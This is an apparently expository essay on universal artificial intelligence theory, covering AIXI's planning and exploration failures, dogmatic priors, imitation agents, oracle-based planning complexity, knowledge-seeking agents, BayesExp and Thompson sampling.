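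Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0. If ζ assigns a 40% probability to the agent swimming after it jumps, jumping has an expected value of 0.4, so the agent stays. The 40% is wrong, because once in the water the agent would compare swimming with sinking and swim. But the agent never jumps, so it never sees the evidence that would correct the estimate. It predicts its actual behaviour perfectly, and no single change of action looks better to it, but it gets 0.5 when it could get 1.

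The shortfall is 0.6 after jumping and 0 after staying, so the theorem's condition fails. This environment doesn't seem unusual, since the same problem can arise whenever an irreversible step is worth taking only if the agent then makes choices it has never made before. Under a good prior over policies, the agent's other sensible choices might be evidence that it would swim, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

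AIXI would jump, because it plans its later actions and assumes it will carry them out. But that assumption can be wrong. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it will misbehave there. Wyeth concludes that there seem to be inherent trade-offs between trusting one's future actions and being able to learn that something may corrupt them.

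The post also includes a more transparent theorem, which Wyeth has since marked as broken because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. The theorem concerns an agent that has a single distribution over actions and percepts and acts in a deterministic environment. The claim is that if this distribution gives a weight of at least 1 − δ to the true environment combined with the agent's actual policy, and δ is small enough, the policy is nearly optimal. Wyeth doesn't think this is true as stated, though a special kind of reflective oracle might make it possible to repair the theorem.

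The swimmer example shows how serious the gap is. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it follows its actual policy, which is to stay. That hypothesis gives jumping zero probability, so Bayes' rule eliminates it when the agent considers what would happen after a jump, and only the remaining 1% counts. If that 1% consists of hypotheses in which the agent jumps and sinks, the agent stays, however small δ is.

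*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a compromise in which the agent maximizes over its next k actions and uses predictions only after that. With k = 2, the swimmer considers jumping and then swimming, so it jumps. As the agent learns to predict its own k-step planning, the values at the end of its search include another k planned steps. This doubles the effective depth, and further learning extends it further. Under additional assumptions about the agent's predictions, this planner converges to optimal planning for any k.

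But the number of values to estimate is |A| · (|A||E|)^(k−1), where |A| is the number of actions and |E| the number of percepts. Suppose the crossing takes ten strokes, missing any stroke means drowning, and the agent gives itself an 80% chance of making each stroke. It jumps only if at most three strokes depend on prediction, since 0.8³ is 0.512 and 0.8⁴ is 0.41. The search must then cover the jump and seven strokes, so k is 8. With two actions and four percepts, this takes 4.2 million value estimates, compared with two when k is 1. The method gets closer to full search as the chain of unfamiliar choices gets longer.

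### Conditioning on success

Predictions of later actions can be useful even if they are very inaccurate. In the 20-bit password environment, an agent that models its later actions as coin tosses can find each bit with two exact event queries, one for each action. For the first bit, the answer is 2^(−19) for the correct action and zero for the other. The agent finds the whole password in 40 queries, whereas testing complete sequences takes about 524,000 tests on average.

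One can also describe this method as conditioning on success. The agent treats its own actions as random, supposes that it will get the reward, and calculates which action it probably took. By Bayes' rule, if all actions are equally likely beforehand, the probability of each action given success is proportional to the probability of success given that action.

The difficulty is the size of the numbers.

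| Correct bits so far | Probability of success after the right next bit | Average number of sampled futures per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000019 | 524,288 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 512 |
| 15 | 0.0625 | 16 |
| 19 | 1 | 1 |

Finding the first bit requires a predictor with error below 2^(−20), about one in a million. An agent that estimates the probability by sampling does almost no better than one that tests sequences at random.

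Even with exact probabilities, the agent can choose the wrong bit if it isn't certain of its environment. Suppose the mixture includes a rival environment that has produced the same percepts so far, but gives a reward at step 20 to any agent that starts with the wrong bit. If this rival has a weight of 0.00001, the probability of success after the wrong bit is 0.00001, about five times the probability after the right one, so the agent picks the wrong bit. A full search would avoid this mistake, because it would find that the right password has a 99.999% chance of success.

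A universal mixture contains many rivals of this kind, and past data can't eliminate them. If the rival's program is 15 bits longer than the true environment's, its relative weight is about 2^(−15), which is 16 times the signal of 2^(−19). For a 44-bit password, the signal falls to 2^(−43), and even a rival with a program 40 bits longer outweighs it.

An agent that conditions on success can also choose badly in an environment it knows perfectly. Suppose action A leads to a lottery that pays with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does next, and action B leads to a prompt that always pays if the agent enters the correct 3-bit password. With random later actions, the probability of success is 0.5 after A and 0.125 after B, so the agent chooses A. A planner would choose B and enter the password.

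The agent could repeat the calculation, using the behaviour it has just derived as the new model of its later actions. In the second round, it would expect to enter the right password after B, so it would choose B. But it derived this behaviour from event queries, so the second round involves queries about a policy that itself consults the predictor. Reflective oracles accept such queries, unlike ordinary predictors.

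### One distribution for actions and percepts

An agent could let the predictor learn its actions instead of assuming that they are random. The most direct way is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies such an agent, called joint AIXI, which plans with percept forecasts from the joint distribution.

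They prove that these forecasts lack a guarantee that the universal mixture ξ provides. In their example environment, each percept copies the preceding action. Because this environment is computable, ξ gives the correct percepts at least some fixed positive probability, whatever the agent does and however long the interaction lasts. The joint distribution has no such lower bound, because it shares M's weakness on sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before it. Restricted to percepts, it therefore does not dominate ξ.

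This result concerns the worst case. The harmful action sequences are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. They also show that Solomonoff's normalisation largely solves the problem for deterministic environments. If such an environment is lower semicomputable and never stops, the normalised probabilities of its percepts converge to 1 for every sequence of actions. It is not known whether something similar holds for random environments. Wyeth argues that with a reflective oracle, a joint mixture and a pair of separate mixtures agree up to a constant factor, so the difference between the two approaches almost disappears.

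In the joint distribution, the agent's actions change the weights of the hypotheses. A hypothesis gains weight if it predicts the agent's actions well, even if it is no better than its rivals at predicting percepts. For example, suppose an agent has to choose between two boxes and gives equal weight to two hypotheses:

- The prize is in the left box, and the agent opens the left box with probability 0.9.
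- The prize is in the right box, and the agent opens the right box with probability 0.9.

If the agent considers opening the left box, the weight of the left-box hypothesis rises from 50% to 90%, and likewise for the right box. The agent therefore expects a 90% chance of winning whichever box it opens, although it has no information about where the prize is.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defends this kind of reasoning for environments that contain similar agents. If an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, its decision to cooperate is good evidence that the copy will cooperate. The boxes contain no such copy, so an action is useful evidence only if the hypotheses that link actions to percepts are realistic.

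Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that avoids updating on actions. It converts each joint hypothesis into an environment and weights that environment only by how well it predicts percepts. This mixture dominates both ξ and the joint forecasts.

### Sampling the next action

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, uses the same rule for updating but drops maximization altogether. Each hypothesis is a program that generates complete histories, including actions. The agent treats its own actions as choices rather than evidence, so it updates the weight of a hypothesis p only by the probabilities that p gave to the observations:

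new weight of p ∝ old weight of p · p(observation | history, action).

It then draws its next action at random from the weighted average of the hypotheses' action probabilities. This takes one sample from the predictor per action, or one per symbol if an action has several symbols. The horizon doesn't matter, and the agent needs no reward.

Ortega proves that such an agent learns to act as a demonstrator would, under conditions that let demonstrations substitute for the agent's own decisions. Whenever an action is due, a coin toss determines whether the world supplies it for the agent to observe or the agent has to choose it. The coin's bias may depend on the history, but the result must be independent of the action that the world would supply, and the agent must not know the result in advance.

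The proof first bounds the predictor's total expected logarithmic loss, relative to the true distribution, on the occasions when the world supplies the action. This loss is at most C = −ln w, where w is the initial weight of the program that describes the world. The proof then uses the coin toss to derive a bound for the occasions when the agent acts. If the agent acts with probability ρ each time, the total divergence between its action probabilities and the demonstrator's is at most C · ρ/(1 − ρ).

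If the history always determines the demonstrator's action, this also bounds the expected number of mistakes. For a world with a 1,000-bit program, C is about 693, so an agent that acts half the time makes at most 693 mistakes on average over an infinite lifetime. If it acts 90% of the time and sees fewer demonstrations, the bound is about 6,240.

The guarantee can fail if the demonstrations are not representative, for example if a teacher demonstrates easy cases and leaves the hard ones to the agent. It can also fail if a recognisable signal marks when the agent has to act, because hypotheses that agree on every demonstration may make different predictions after the signal.

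Ortega states explicitly that the agent loses any guarantee about reward. If the demonstrator takes the better of two actions 70% of the time, the agent learns to do the same, whereas an agent that maximized reward would always take the better one. The result doesn't guarantee safety either, because it limits only how much the agent differs from the demonstrator, not the consequences of its actions.

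However, the demonstrator can be a very good planner. Ortega shows that the agent can learn any computable rule for responding to prompts, including one that follows the optimal policy for whatever partly observed, fixed-horizon environment the prompt describes. New prompts can keep arriving forever, so an agent that makes only finitely many mistakes eventually responds correctly even to prompts it hasn't seen before.

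This has a consequence for passwords that Ortega doesn't discuss. Suppose each prompt is the source code of a program that accepts exactly one password, and the demonstrations give the right passwords. A teacher can produce such examples easily by choosing a password first and writing the program around it. A short program can find the password from the source code by trying every possibility. The agent therefore eventually gives the right password for programs it has never seen, using one sample for each bit.

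The agent does no searching here, but the predictor's forecasts depend on the result of a search. The brute-force program gets its full weight because the Solomonoff prior doesn't depend on running time. However, the bound limits only the total number of mistakes, not when they occur, so the predictor may get an important question wrong.

### Using the predictor as a computer

An agent can also use an oracle for computation without any demonstrations. The best-known results are about Kolmogorov-random strings rather than the Solomonoff prior. A string is Kolmogorov-random if no program shorter than the string can print it. According to *Random strings and tt-degrees of Turing complete C.E. sets* (2014), a program with an oracle that recognises these strings can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, in polynomial time. This holds for both plain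 and prefix complexity, and for every universal machine.

The result goes back to *Power from Random Strings*, which Eric Allender, Harry Buhrman and three others published in 2006. Its main idea is to use a hard problem in PSPACE to build a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a short random seed into a long string. If a generator turns 100 bits into 1,000, a short program containing the seed can print the output, so no output is random in Kolmogorov's sense. Many other strings of that length are random, so the oracle can distinguish the generator's outputs from typical strings. Known theorems show how to turn any test that distinguishes them into a fast method for solving the PSPACE problem used to build the generator.

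Planning over a fixed number of steps is in PSPACE if the environment's program uses little memory. A search can explore the tree of possible futures one branch at a time and keep only a few running totals per level. With two actions, four percepts and 20 steps, it would go through 2⁶⁰ futures but store totals for only 20 levels. The theorem therefore implies that an agent with the oracle could find the best action in polynomial time.

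The agent doesn't need to know the environment. A limited version of AIXI could use a mixture containing only programs of up to l bits that use up to s bits of memory. A planner can calculate the mixture's forecasts by running these programs one after another and adding up their weights, using counters to detect programs stuck in a loop. This takes exponential time but only polynomial memory. With the oracle, the agent could therefore choose exactly the same action as this AIXI, even when actions tie, in time polynomial in l, s, the horizon and the length of the history. This application to AIXI is an inference from the theorem. By comparison, Hutter's AIXItl takes time proportional to 2^l for each action.

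Shuichi Hirahara's 2020 paper *Unexpected hardness results for Kolmogorov complexity under uniform reductions* strengthened the theorem to cover the class EXP^NP, which includes every problem that a program can solve in exponential time. In a known environment with 100-bit states, working backwards through all 2¹⁰⁰ states takes exponential time, even if the agent's lifetime is 2¹⁰⁰ steps. With the oracle, planning in this environment would take polynomial time too.

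### From random strings to the Solomonoff prior

The argument for PSPACE seems to carry over to an oracle for M, at least for an agent that can toss coins. This is an inference from how the proof works, since none of these theorems is about such an oracle. The proof needs a test that most strings pass and the generator's outputs fail, and M provides one. For strings of 1,000 bits, the test is whether M(x) is below 2^(−500). The probabilities of all these strings add up to at most 1, so at most 2⁵⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings can fail. Any string x printed by a 200-bit program fails, because M(x) is then at least 2^(−200).

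This test tolerates fairly large errors. If the agent calculates M(x) by multiplying 1,000 next-bit forecasts, each wrong by up to 10%, the product is wrong by a factor of at most 2¹⁵². For the string with a 200-bit program, the estimate is still at least 2^(−352), well above the threshold. For all but about one in a thousand strings, M(x) is at most 2^(−990), so the estimate stays well below the threshold. By contrast, reading halting answers directly from M on a specially designed machine requires the predictor to be correct to thousands of binary places.

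However, the forecasts must be this accurate for every string the agent asks about, including strings it would never observe. By Putnam's argument, no program can provide such forecasts.

Replacing the oracle with a computable version appears to remove most of its power. In *Reductions to the set of random strings*, Allender, Buhrman and colleagues (2014) consider strings that no short program can print within a time limit. They prove that a problem is in P/poly if a program can use these strings to solve it in polynomial time for every sufficiently large limit. P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length. Most complexity theorists doubt that every problem in PSPACE has such circuits. If they are right, time-limited oracles can't provide a general shortcut for planning of this kind.

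The uncomputable oracle also has limits. With the universal machine that Milovanov constructed, it doesn't make halting questions easy. *Random strings and tt-degrees* also gives an upper limit on what polynomial-time programs can solve if they fix all their questions in advance. If such programs can solve a computable problem no matter which universal machine defines prefix complexity, the problem is in PSPACE. These limits may not apply to M, which can reveal more than which strings are random.

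The polynomial time bound also gives little idea of how many queries an actual planning problem would take. The agent first has to translate its problem into the hard problem behind the generator, then recover the answer through many rounds of testing strings. The theorems give no practical estimate of the number of queries for a 20-step plan, and an ordinary search may well need fewer when the horizon is short.

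## Whether good predictions yield good plans

An agent with an exact universal predictor and unlimited queries can still choose badly. The predictor learns from the results of actions the agent took, but a plan also depends on what would happen after actions the agent has never tried.

### What the guarantees cover

Solomonoff's bound implies that M's expected total squared error is finite for any computable source. The universal mixture ξ has a similar bound for predicting percepts, and the bound depends on the weight of the true environment. But this second bound covers only errors on percepts that follow the actions the agent actually takes.

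Hutter's theorem that ξ's estimate of a policy's value converges to the true value likewise holds only while the agent follows that policy. Leike's proof shows why. The true environment has positive weight in ξ, so the probabilities that the two assign to every future event under the policy converge. A value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so two values can't differ by more than the largest difference in probability for any event. AIXI therefore learns how much reward its own behaviour will bring.

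Neither result applies to other behaviour. For example, suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.5, and the agent considers two environments. In the generous one, which has weight 0.2, taking B once gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. In the harsh one, which has weight 0.8, taking B once gives a reward of 0 forever.

| Environment | Next reward after A | Value of always taking A | Value of taking B |
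|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Harsh | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The agent takes A. Both environments assigned probability 1 to the resulting reward, so their weights stay the same, and the agent makes the same choice a million steps later. If the generous environment is the true one, the agent's forecasts have no error and its estimate of its own value is exact, but it gets only half the reward it could get.

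Avoiding B is reasonable here, since the agent thinks it will probably be disastrous. But the agent can also avoid B when trying it risks little. Suppose that trying B in the harsh environment loses only one step's reward, after which the agent can return to A. With geometric discounting, trying B is worthwhile if the generous environment's weight is above (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), or about 1% for γ = 0.99. If the generous environment's program is 10 bits longer than the harsh one's, its relative weight is about 0.1%, and the agent never tries B.

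Laurent Orseau proved in 2013 that AIXI has this problem for every universal machine. In Leike's account of the proof, β gives reward ½ at every step, while α, taken at step t, starts a period without reward so long that at most 1/t of the discount weight remains when it ends. If AIXI took α infinitely often, the true value of its behaviour at those moments would tend to zero, and so would its estimate of that value. But this environment has some positive weight w in ξ, and always taking β there would have value ½, so the estimate can't fall below w/2. AIXI must therefore eventually stop taking α.

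Another environment is the same up to that point, but in it α later leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI receives the same percepts as before, so it never takes α and gets ½ instead of 1. Orseau calls this the good enough effect.

### Universal machines that prevent exploration

The choice of universal machine can do more damage than this. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow almost any computable policy π, such as always pressing the same button. They define an environment ν that copies ξ while the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever after the first departure. The new universal mixture is

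ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

Every percept has the same probability under ν and ξ while the agent follows π, so experience leaves their relative weights at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).

Suppose ε is 0.01 and following π has value 0.02 under ξ. It has the same value under ν, and therefore under ξ′. Departing from π has value 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value under ξ′ is at most 0.0099. The agent therefore keeps pressing the button for 0.02, even if another button would give a reward of 1 forever. In general, AIXI follows π as long as the expected reward from doing so is above ε.

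Leike and Hutter apply this to a task in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets every third bit right, so does AIXI, which is worse than guessing at random. If the percepts also reveal the correct bits, AIXI learns to forecast them but still gives wrong answers, because it expects endless punishment for departing from π. The dogma doesn't stop an agent that cares only about the next reward from departing from π when π is about to answer wrongly, since that agent has nothing to lose.

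For an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps, a different machine makes every policy optimal. The machine reads m extra bits before each program, and these bits determine which of the agent's binary actions it flips. With m = 2, every pair of actions reaches the program as 00, 01, 10 and 11 with equal weight. The percepts then don't depend on the actions, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

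Another weakness of AIXItl is that it runs only programs with a proof that they never overestimate their own expected reward. Leike describes a universal machine that also searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, and would output an overestimate if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds. But arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so no program on this machine has the required proof, and AIXItl can't run any of them.

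### What happens to AIXI's optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy is. If a second policy does better than the first in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. A computable environment can reproduce that history, then give reward 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The second policy does worse in that environment, so it isn't at least as good in every environment.

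Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that averages a policy's value over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. With the universal mixture's weights, this is the policy's value under ξ at the start of its life. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the same machine defines both the agent and the test, but not necessarily if the machines differ:

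- An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score within ε of the minimum on the original test.
- For any AIXI, there is a test on which it scores at most ε while other policies score at least 1 − ε. The test gives nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and any other leads to reward 1 forever.
- For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a test on which it scores within ε of the maximum.

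Changing the universal Turing machine changes the bound on M's prediction errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no similar theorem holds for AIXI, and they conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of machine.

### Natural machines and prior experience

There is no accepted definition of a natural universal machine. This makes it hard to dismiss Leike and Hutter's machines on the grounds that nobody would choose them, though Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive a definition from how easily universal machines simulate each other, but found that the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

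Another option is to require that the chosen machine and some reference machine can simulate each other with short programs. This excludes the action-flipping machine for long lifetimes, because that machine needs m extra bits to run an ordinary program. The requirement is less effective against the dogmatic machine, which needs only 7 extra bits to run an ordinary program when ε = 0.01. Simulating the dogmatic machine on the reference machine takes a description of π, and a policy like "always press the same button" has a short description. This option also requires someone to choose the reference machine.

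Prior experience can help if it comes from a policy that explores. Hutter proved that AIXI's value approaches the optimum on a history produced by another policy if some sequence of policies approaches the optimal value on that history in every environment in the class. Leike interprets this to mean that AIXI can learn enough from a sufficiently exploratory history, even if it wouldn't explore enough by itself.

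In the dogmatic example, a single departure from π that brings some reward refutes ν permanently. But a machine could instead favour an environment that punishes only departures after step one million, which no shorter history can refute. The agent also can't tell when it has explored enough, because it would have to compare its value with the best possible value in the true environment.

### Agents that seek knowledge

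The remaining reply is to add exploration. Orseau and colleagues proposed agents that maximise knowledge instead of reward, and Leike and Hutter study how hard two of them are to compute. The entropy-seeking agent maximises the Shannon entropy of its future percepts, a measure of how unpredictable they are. The information-seeking agent maximises its expected information gain, which is how much it expects those percepts to reduce its uncertainty about which environment it is in.

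Suppose an agent can either toss a fair coin or open a box that reveals which of two environments, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, is real. The toss has an entropy of 1 bit and the box only 0.47 bits, so the entropy-seeking agent keeps tossing the coin. The information-seeking agent opens the box, because the toss gives it no information about which environment is real. The two agents agree if every environment is deterministic.

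Missing probability can also mislead an entropy-seeking agent. In an example from Leike and Hutter, action α produces a percept only 10% of the time, but that percept reveals which of two equally likely environments is real. Action β produces the same percept in both environments 50% of the time. With either action, the interaction otherwise ends. The entropy formula gives 0.43 bits for α and 0.5 bits for β, so the agent chooses β and learns nothing. After Solomonoff's normalisation, α has an entropy of 1 bit and β has 0.

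With a finite horizon, the known upper bounds for computing knowledge-seeking agents are no higher than those for AIXI under W. The entropy and information values are then limit computable, because they are sums, products, quotients and logarithms of limit-computable functions. Exactly optimal policies are therefore in Δ⁰₃, and some ε-optimal ones are limit computable. Leike and Hutter note in their 2017 manuscript that both bounds rise by one level for an infinite discounted future. The argument for W doesn't apply there because it requires that each further step only add to the total, and a longer horizon can lower the entropy or information value.

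### Weak asymptotic optimality and BayesExp

An agent that seeks only knowledge never uses it to obtain reward. One guarantee for agents that do both is weak asymptotic optimality. Let V*(k) be the best possible value after the agent's history at step k, and V(k) the value of its own policy there. The agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

(1/t) · Σ (V*(k) − V(k)) → 0 with probability 1, summed over k = 1 to t, as t → ∞.

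The agent may make serious mistakes infinitely often, as long as the fraction of time they take up tends to zero. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can make the gap between its value and the optimal value tend to zero in all computable environments. An environment may change at any time, so the agent has to keep exploring for a whole effective horizon at a time.

Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores only when it expects to learn more than a threshold εₜ, which falls towards zero. At step t, it calculates the greatest information gain it can expect over the next H steps, where H is the effective horizon for εₜ. If this exceeds εₜ, it follows the information-seeking policy for H steps; otherwise it acts like AIXI for one step. Acting like AIXI is then nearly optimal in the long run, because little remains to be learned about any course of action within the horizon.

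The best known upper bound for BayesExp is Δ⁰₃. In their limit computable variant, Leike and Hutter replace its exactly optimal policies with ones that are 2^(−t)-optimal for reward and εₜ/2-optimal for information. Their Theorem 15 states that this agent is still weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments. It requires a computable, never increasing sequence of positive thresholds for which

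εₜ → 0 and H/(t · εₜ) → 0.

The proof doesn't cover the case where the best information gain equals εₜ exactly, which the agent can't detect from converging estimates. The agent can avoid the problem by estimating the gain to within εₜ/4 and exploring when the estimate exceeds 3εₜ/4. It then explores whenever the gain is above εₜ, and only when the gain is above εₜ/2.

The condition on the horizon keeps exploration rare. Roughly, if the agent can learn at most B bits about its environment, and each exploration phase up to step t gives the agent more than εₜ bits, there are at most B/εₜ phases. Each lasts about H steps, so exploration takes up at most a fraction B · H/(t · εₜ) of the first t steps.

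With geometric weights, γ = 0.99 and εₜ = 1/√t, the ratio H/(t · εₜ) is 0.69 at step one million and 0.011 at step ten billion. The condition is met, but the guarantee may not take effect for a very long time. With γ(t) = 1/t², the horizon is about t/εₜ, so the ratio grows and the theorem doesn't apply. Lattimore proved that no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if the horizon grows in proportion to t.

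Leike and Hutter ended their 2015 paper with three open questions, and their 2017 manuscript doesn't settle any of them.

| Question | Answer expected in 2015 | Position in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the Δ⁰₃ bound for knowledge-seeking policies be improved? | No | Same bound |
| Is BayesExp limit computable? | No | Δ⁰₃ stated as an upper bound, limit computability unknown |
| Do the lower bounds for the measure mixtures M̄ and M̄_norm hold for every universal machine? | Yes | Still listed as open |

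### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling explores without calculating information gain. The agent repeatedly draws an environment at random and acts optimally for it until the next draw. In the example with the generous and harsh environments, the agent draws the generous one with probability 0.2 each time, so it tries B after five draws on average.

Leike proves that, in every environment of the class, the expected gap between the best possible value and the agent's value tends to zero. Unlike the result for BayesExp, this holds for any discount function. The reason is fairly intuitive in deterministic environments. If the agent draws an environment that predicts too much reward, the actual rewards fall short and that environment loses weight. An environment that predicts too little may go undetected while the agent follows the policy for that environment. But the true environment always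 keeps some weight, so the agent sometimes draws it, or one with a similarly good policy, and then receives more reward than the mistaken environment predicted. Leike needs a different proof for random environments, because predicted and actual rewards can also differ, or match, by chance.

The gap can still be large infinitely often, as long as the probability of a large gap tends to zero. Exploration can also lose a lot of reward. In an example based on Leike's, one slot machine pays 0.999 every time, and exactly one of 1,000 others pays 1 every time while the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that maximises expected reward, as AIXI does, stays with the first machine and earns 1 less in total than if it had always played the best one. Thompson sampling tries about 500 machines before it finds the best one, and earns about 500 less.

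### Traps

Asymptotic guarantees compare the agent with the best it can still do, regardless of what it has already lost. In the original example, where B is irreversible, exploring B means accepting an 80% chance, by the agent's own estimate, of never getting any reward again. BayesExp explores B as soon as its threshold falls below 0.72 bits, the information B would provide. If the environment is harsh, the best possible value is then zero, so the agent counts as optimal from that point on. Leike and Hutter therefore doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good criterion.

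A stricter criterion is regret, the difference between the undiscounted total reward of the best policy for the environment and that of the agent. No agent can keep regret low in every environment. For example, in one environment, taking action α first leads to reward 0 forever, and taking β first leads to reward 1 forever. In a second environment, these effects are reversed. No observation distinguishes the two before the first action, so every policy loses, on average, at least half of the available reward in at least one of them.

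Leike shows that regret per step tends to zero for Thompson sampling and some other policies if the agent can recover from its mistakes. More precisely, the best value available after t steps of the worst behaviour must approach the value available after t steps of optimal behaviour. The discount weights must also be positive and never increase, and the horizon must grow more slowly than t. Geometric weights satisfy these conditions on discounting, but they make recoverability a strong assumption, because the horizon stays fixed and the agent never gets more time to undo a mistake.
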